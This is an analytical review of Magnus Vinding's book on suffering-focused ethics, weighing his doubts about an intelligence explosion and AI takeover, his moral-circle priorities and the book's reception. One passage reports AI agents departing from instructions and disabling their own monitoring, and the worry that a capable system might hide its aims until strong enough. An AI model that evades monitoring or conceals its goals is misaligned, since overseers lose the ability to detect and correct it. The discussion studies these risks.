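Gloor expects a sharp change when AI begins to improve AI. Vinding replies that machines have long helped to build better machines, and that growth has stayed gradual. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips, and the new chips make those computers faster, which helps the engineers design the next chips. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger. Vinding argues that if we suddenly had a million times as many agents writing software,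 shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back.

But partial automation can have modest effects for a long time and large ones near the end. Suppose machines do part of a research project almost instantly, and humans do the remaining share s at their old speed. The project can then go at most 1/s times as fast:

- humans do half: 2 times as fast
- humans do a tenth: 10 times as fast
- humans do a hundredth: 100 times as fast

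So the slow growth of the past is weak evidence about what happens when machines take over most of the remaining work. Vinding can fairly reply that s also includes digging up materials, building factories and waiting for experiments, all of which are still needed when the researchers are software. He guesses that a team of superhuman researchers would not have come close to halving the time it took to get the hardware ready for AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

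In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding cites supercomputer performance as evidence that growth will stay gradual. The combined performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers grew exponentially until about 2013, then fell further and further behind that trend.

But he misjudged the growth in computing power used for the largest AI training runs. In the same essay, he wrote that this rapid growth did not seem to have continued after 2018, and he doubted that companies could sustain it, given DeepMind's mounting losses. Developers have since trained models with far more computing power than anyone used in 2018.

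Vinding is more convincing when he doubts that a single AI could double the growth rate of the whole economy. World output has long grown by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. At 6 percent, it would double in about 12, which is still far slower than what people usually mean by an explosion. But an AI system could become dangerous before it made the world much richer, so slow economic growth is only limited reassurance.

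### How much room there is above us

Vinding uses chess to argue that the best humans may already be close to the limit of possible skill. Chess Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' scores. A beginner has about 800 points, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3600, which puts Carlsen's peak some 2,100 points above a beginner and only about 700 below perfection. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion. Vinding thinks many other complex skills follow a similar pattern, especially those we evolved to be good at, such as dealing with other people.

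But 700 points is an enormous gap for anyone who has to play the game. By the standard formula, Carlsen's expected score per game against a perfect player would be

1 / (1 + 10^((3600 − 2882)/400)) ≈ 0.016,

or about three draws and 97 losses in 100 games. If an AI had a similar lead over us in persuasion or military planning, few people would find it comforting that we were close to the maximum. Chess also has fixed rules and a best possible result, and it is unclear whether science has a ceiling of that kind.

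Some of Vinding's other examples of things computers couldn't do are now out of date. In 2018, he listed meaningful conversation and learning quickly from a few examples, but language models now do both.

### One in a thousand

Gloor writes that we cannot rule out an intelligence explosion. Vinding answers that we can rule out almost nothing, and that Gloor's reasoning gives no grounds for putting the probability of an AI takeover above about one in a thousand. He finds the spam filter as implausible as a Bugatti in the Stone Age, because people would build many slightly weaker machines first and would work all along to make each one do what they wanted. AlphaZero's designers, for example, had no trouble giving it the goal of winning, but found it difficult to make it good at the game.

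Winning at Go is an unusually easy goal to specify, though. OpenAI has since documented agents that departed from their instructions, and ABC News reported in October 2026 that some had disabled their own monitoring. These cases undermine Vinding's suggestion that competence is the hard part and that getting the goals right will largely follow without extra work. They also give some support to his point about weaker versions, since developers saw the failures before the systems could take over anything. But a more capable system might hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them, as Gloor warns, which would make earlier tests much less useful.

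Vinding also fears that developers might succeed in making AI serve humans. He considers the risk that future software will serve only humans and share our indifference to other animals much greater than the risk that it will be indifferent to us.

To show how the disagreements add up, he treats Gloor's argument as a chain of eight steps and multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. He picked the numbers for illustration, but says their range roughly reflects the two men's views:

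- Gloor: 0.77
- three in four at every step: 0.75^8 ≈ 0.1
- even odds at every step: 0.5^8 ≈ 0.004
- Vinding: 0.00000004

The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that every step is necessary. If humans could lose control in several ways, multiplying the steps of only one would underestimate the total probability. And by the book's own reasoning about expected value, even a probability of 0.004 matters a lot if the whole future depends on it. A low probability therefore isn't enough to decide what to prioritize unless the alternatives have comparable stakes.

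In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) objects to making the probability of a takeover so central. Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever has it, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. If so, people who find a rogue AI implausible are wrong to dismiss existential risk. This argument also counts against anyone who would stop worrying if the chance of a takeover were one in a thousand. But Nielsen thinks much alignment research speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities, which supports Vinding's doubts about technical work.

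### Whether human control would be better

Vinding's strongest argument is that humans could also colonize space, and that everything Gloor fears from a rogue AI could happen under our control. This argument doesn't depend on any forecast of AI progress. We might use suffering workers, simulate animal evolution or fight interstellar wars, and competition would favor whoever wanted to expand most. Vinding considers human-led colonization much more likely than an AI takeover, and sees no reason to think it would involve less suffering. Gloor replies in effect that an AI would turn more matter and energy into complex computation. Vinding answers that humans with near-optimal tools would eventually expand at much the same pace.

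Tomasik gives a 52 percent probability that human-controlled AI would result in less suffering than uncontrolled AI. For anyone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, this makes keeping humans in control far less valuable than it looks. If we assume for simplicity that the difference in suffering is equally large in either case, securing human control is worth 4 percent (0.52 − 0.48) of what it would be worth if we were certain that humans would do better. Someone who also cares about human survival or future happiness would judge it very differently. Vinding recognizes this, noting that many prominent advocates of AI safety want humanity to survive and stay in control.

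For the same reasons, Vinding (2024) doubts in *Thoughts on AI pause* that pushing for a halt in AI development is among the best ways to reduce suffering. He doesn't oppose a pause, and he agrees that preventing horrific AI-controlled outcomes is morally urgent. But he thinks preventing horrific human-controlled outcomes is about equally urgent, and that most advocates of a pause are too confident that it would help. He has never been against all technical work on AI, and his list of more promising options includes worst-case AI safety, which is technical work aimed at preventing the worst outcomes rather than at keeping humans in control.

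In the 2022 essay, Vinding also questions the usual argument for concentrating on sudden change, that more is at stake. A set of values could also become permanently entrenched after slow growth, and a slower transition leaves more time to learn and to avoid accidental harm. He suggests saving money for later, building a movement, and improving the values and institutions that will shape how people use AI. This advice is good if the transition takes many decades, as he thinks it could. If it comes much sooner, the savings and gradual changes in public values may arrive after companies and governments have made the most important decisions.

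## The priorities it recommends and how readers received the book

In chapter 9, Vinding suggests four things to work on: promoting deeper concern for extreme suffering, reducing s-risks, widening the circle of beings we care about, and researching how to prevent suffering. He mentions work on AI only as something that "some believe" is the best way to reduce s-risks. All four depend on which beings count morally, a question he discusses in chapter 8.

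### Animals on farms and in the wild

Vinding argues against speciesism, or discrimination by species, by testing the reasons people give for caring less about animals. If the reason is intelligence, then humans who can't speak or plan ahead should matter less too, and hardly anyone accepts that. If the reason is that bigger brains feel more pain, then adults should feel more pain than children. The number of neurons may also be a poor guide, because more than half of ours are in the cerebellum, which seems to contribute little to conscious experience. He also quotes Richard Dawkins, who suggests that an unintelligent animal might need more pain than we do because it can't work out what to avoid.

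This doesn't prove that a fish suffers as much as a person, but the priorities wouldn't change much even if animals counted for far less than humans. By Vinding's figure, humans make up fewer than one in 10,000 of the world's sentient vertebrates. If each of the others counted for a thousandth of a human, together they would count about ten times as much as humanity. Someone who thinks we owe more to our own species can reject that reasoning, but would still have to justify American slaughterhouses accidentally boiling roughly a million birds alive each year.

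Vinding concludes that we should abolish animal agriculture and stop fishing, which kills more vertebrates than any other human activity, usually without stunning them. He also concludes that we should help wild animals, because most suffering happens in the wild, where animals starve, carry parasites and get eaten alive. He considers it speciesist to ignore a starving deer just because nature caused its hunger, since we think we should relieve human poverty even when we did nothing to cause it.

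The comparison is a reason to look for ways to help, but it doesn't show whether any exist. Removing predators, for example, might only leave more animals to starve. Vinding mentions David Pearce's proposal to regulate the fertility of wild species and turn nature reserves into a kind of welfare state. For now, he mostly wants research and for more people to agree that the problem matters, which seems about right since nobody knows what would work.

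### Ten days of torture per century

Vinding wants to promote concern for extreme suffering because values drive what people do. He would do it with arguments and with accounts of real cases, as in his own book. To show how much depends on values, he compares two principles. Under the first, we never allow a single instance of the worst suffering for any amount of happiness. Under the second, we allow the trade from chapter 6, one day of it for every ten years of sublime happiness. He then imagines that we colonize space and that 10^30 beings live for a hundred years each:

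- total years lived: 10^30 × 100 = 10^32
- worst suffering allowed, at one day in 3,650: 10^32 / 3,650 ≈ 2.7 × 10^28 years
- the same, if we demand 10^15 times more happiness: about 2.7 × 10^13 years

Even the last figure is about 2,000 times the age of the universe.

The population isn't unusually large for this literature. Nick Bostrom's lower bound for the human life-years the universe could support is 10^34, a hundred times Vinding's total. But the calculation assumes that we fill the universe and that everyone is sublimely happy the rest of the time. It also gives the most suffering the second principle would permit, rather than the amount its supporters want or expect. They would much prefer the same future without the torture. If they accept exactly this ratio of happiness to torture, they value a future with that much torture no more than an empty one.

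The sum also leaves out who suffers. If everyone shares the larger amount equally, each being gets ten days of torture in a century of bliss, which some people might accept for themselves. If everyone shares the smaller amount equally, each gets less than a billionth of a second, which is too short to feel. The smaller amount involves real torture only if it falls on relatively few beings, for instance 270 billion who spend their whole lives in agony. Plenty of people who would accept a day of torture for their own bliss would refuse to impose this on somebody else, and neither of Vinding's principles describes them. Those who would impose it can reply that the victims are fewer than one in 10^18, but they have to say that 270 billion lives of torture are acceptable for the sake of everyone else's bliss.

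### S-risks and the wider circle

Vinding gives three reasons to take s-risks seriously even though they sound far-fetched. First, a small probability is enough if the outcome is bad enough. Second, such an outcome could come about in many ways, so the total probability may not be that small. Third, we are prone to wishful thinking, so we should distrust our urge to dismiss the idea.

Vinding doesn't estimate the probability, and the third reason gives no basis for doing so. The second reason is reasonable, but an estimate of the probability of an AI takeover should likewise count every route that leads to it, and Vinding's eight-step estimate didn't.

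Vinding's remedies for s-risks include the other items on his list. He thinks deeper concern for suffering and a wider moral circle are both necessary, but neither is enough alone. People who cared about every sentient being but not especially about agony might accept astronomical amounts of it for the sake of even more happiness, while those who cared deeply about agony only in humans might ignore it in everyone else.

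It's easy to agree that neither is enough, but "necessary" seems too strong. Tobias Baumann points out in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* that stunning and basic welfare laws already prevent much of the suffering farms would otherwise cause, even in societies that care fairly little about animals. He hopes that a little concern will also prevent much suffering in the future. If he is right, campaigners may do more good by spreading mild concern for all sentient beings than by persuading a few people that nothing can outweigh agony.

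Vinding wants to widen the circle of moral concern mainly for the sake of beings that don't exist yet. We may create artificial minds that can suffer, and they could outnumber us by far more than animals do now. He would start with the animals we already mistreat, since that reduces suffering today and may teach people to think more clearly about non-human minds. But software has no face and doesn't scream, so people who learn to care about pigs may not extend that concern to it.

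Research comes last on the list. Vinding wants to know, for example, which institutions best prevent extreme suffering and how to get more people to prioritize it. He points to the research agendas of the Center on Long-Term Risk and his own Center for Reducing Suffering.

### A suspicious convergence

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis explains why people who already campaign for animals should be wary of the welcome claim that this may also be the best thing for the far future. He imagines Oliver, who thinks that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera happens to be best for that too.

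Even when two goals are correlated, the best option for one may not be the best for the other. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best sprinter is rarely the best discus thrower, partly because elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Chance also matters, because among many good options, one that is slightly worse for the first goal will probably do better on the other things the second goal requires. Lewis cites animal charities as an example of wrongly assuming that one option is best for both goals, and admits to having argued the same way for charities that fight poverty.

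Vinding's example of fighting slavery in 1800 to reduce later racism fits one of the exceptions Lewis allows, since the two goals were so closely linked that it isn't surprising if the same action was best for both. The link between farmed animals today and artificial minds in the future is much looser. Even if animal advocacy is the right field, the campaign that spares the most hens this year is probably not the one that does the most for digital minds in 2200. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects many weak arguments that such convergence wouldn't be suspicious, but doesn't claim that it happens.

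The objection is weaker against chapter 9, where Vinding calls concern for today's animals only "a reasonable place to start". Even Lewis agrees that what is best for one cause is likely to be pretty good for another.

### Whether new values last

Values also have to last long enough to matter. Baumann considers whether they return to an equilibrium, as an ecosystem might, perhaps because each campaign provokes a countercampaign. He suspects that the Westboro Baptist Church, which campaigns against gay people, may have produced more gay-rights activists. Another possibility is that technology determines what people value. If industrialization ended slavery by making it unprofitable, the abolitionist of 1800 seems a weaker model for altruists today.

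Baumann answers that democracy, feminism and anti-racism all changed values on a large scale, at least partly through advocacy, and that nobody has founded a movement against anti-speciesism. The history is encouraging, but the lack of opposition may only mean that anti-speciesists haven't yet threatened anyone's business. His better answer is that advocacy can also recruit people who then work on whatever turns out to be decisive in the next few decades, including AI, so it can be useful even if it doesn't change the values of the year 3000.

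Better values don't always lead to better actions. Baumann's example is that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness. By Vinding's account of life in the wild, that could preserve a great deal of suffering.

In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that changing long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. One of his arguments, as Baumann summarizes it, is that groups promoting opposing values may cancel each other out. Baumann replies that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites. This reply works well for widening the moral circle, since few people have a stake in keeping theirs small, but less well for Vinding's first priority. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy beings and someone who would rather leave it empty than risk the agony do want opposite things, and the money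 they spend on persuading the public may largely be wasted.

Vinding's later *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* considers what to do if we can't tell at all how our actions affect the far future. He suggests virtue ethics as a supporting layer that can still guide us when other moral views "fall silent".

### Anthis on values and AI

Six weeks before the book came out, Jacy Reese Anthis made a much more detailed case for the third priority in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018). He compares that priority directly with AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI behave as its designers intend. He thanks Vinding for feedback. Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how to expand the moral circle.

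Anthis thinks the far future is worth close to zero in expectation, because the bad possibilities roughly cancel the good ones. On this view, ensuring that humanity survives is less valuable than making the future better. He puts the chance that our descendants will fail to care about all sentient beings at about 5 to 30 percent, and calls this a very intuitive estimate. Unlike Vinding, he weighs happiness against suffering much as the average effective altruist does, so a reader can reject everything in chapters 6 and 7 and still have a reason to expand the moral circle.

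On tractability, Anthis gives alignment a slight edge, since technical research tends to be easier than changing society. His case therefore relies on neglectedness, and how neglected each cause looks depends on what he counts. Only his own institute worked explicitly on the moral circle for the sake of the far future, while at least half a dozen organizations worked on alignment. But the leading farm animal charities had about $7.5 million in 2016, against $6.6 million for alignment, so if they count too, work on the moral circle no longer looks more neglected. These ten-year-old figures don't show which cause is more neglected in 2026.

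Lewis, who had given the institute $1,000 on condition that Anthis publish the essay, wrote a critical reply on the forum. He argued that a wide moral circle is neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to go well. Speciesist designers might still build a system that learns values without copying their mistakes, and kind designers might be careless or caught in an arms race. He added that if the aim is to influence the people who build AI, a petting zoo at DeepMind looks better than a campaign against factory farming.

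He is right that good values in the designers can't guarantee a good outcome. But a system that learns what people want will also learn that most of them want cheap meat, so it could easily copy the mistake he hopes it will avoid. His point about whom to persuade is harder to answer. Baumann also suggests shaping the values of the people who shape technology, and Anthis finds this kind of targeting fairly compelling, though he isn't excited about the petting zoo. Vinding's advice to expose cruelty to the general public looks slow by comparison. Anthis and Paez (2021) later argued for the wider circle in *Moral circle expansion*, published in the journal *Futures*.

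### Endorsements and readers

The Goodreads page for Vinding's book has six endorsements. Oscar Horta, a moral philosopher at the University of Santiago de Compostela, praises it for explaining issues "often overlooked in the effective altruist literature". Ben Davidow, who edited a collection of advice for animal activists, says it taught him "a ton" despite his years in the movement. The others come from Pearce, Jonathan Leighton, Lara André and Manu Herrán. In his acknowledgments, Vinding thanks all six for comments or feedback. He dedicated the book to Pearce, who had encouraged him to write it, and Horta co-founded Animal Ethics, a group Vinding recommends in chapter 8. Their praise shows that people who already shared his concerns thought he had presented them well.

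Ordinary readers mostly liked it too. On Goodreads, the book has 46 ratings averaging about 4.3, and 38 of them are four or five stars. One reader switched to a different degree, hoping to do more good. Another found the rebuttals to romantic ideas about happiness "a bit handwavy", and a third wanted a closer look at what suffering is. A fourth was unsure about the arguments against classical utilitarianism but called the book a great, succinct introduction, while a fifth recommended Peter Singer and William MacAskill instead. One review only reproduces the original table of contents, in which chapter 9 opens with a section called "Avoid Trying to Destroy the World". That section is not in chapter 9 of the 2022 edition.

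A web search found no published reviews of the book and no academic papers that cite it, though scholarly databases may contain a few citations. On the movement's own site, the EA Forum, *AI risk skepticism* (2020) lists Vinding's collection of arguments against a sudden intelligence explosion, but not this book.

The Center for Reducing Suffering still promotes the book. It offers a free download and a limited number of free printed copies, links to an audiobook, and asks readers to leave reviews. A commenter on Vinding's announcement of a later book, *Compassionate Purpose*, wrote that one of his free books had brought them into effective altruism, but did not say which one.

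Vinding later expanded much of the book in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*. In footnotes to the revised chapter 9, he refers readers to the later book's chapters on promoting concern for suffering (chapter 12), s-risks (chapter 14) and research (chapter 16). Robert Daoust, who had given feedback on the 2018 book, chose the later one when he added a title by Vinding to *EA reading list*, a 2020 collection on suffering-focused ethics.
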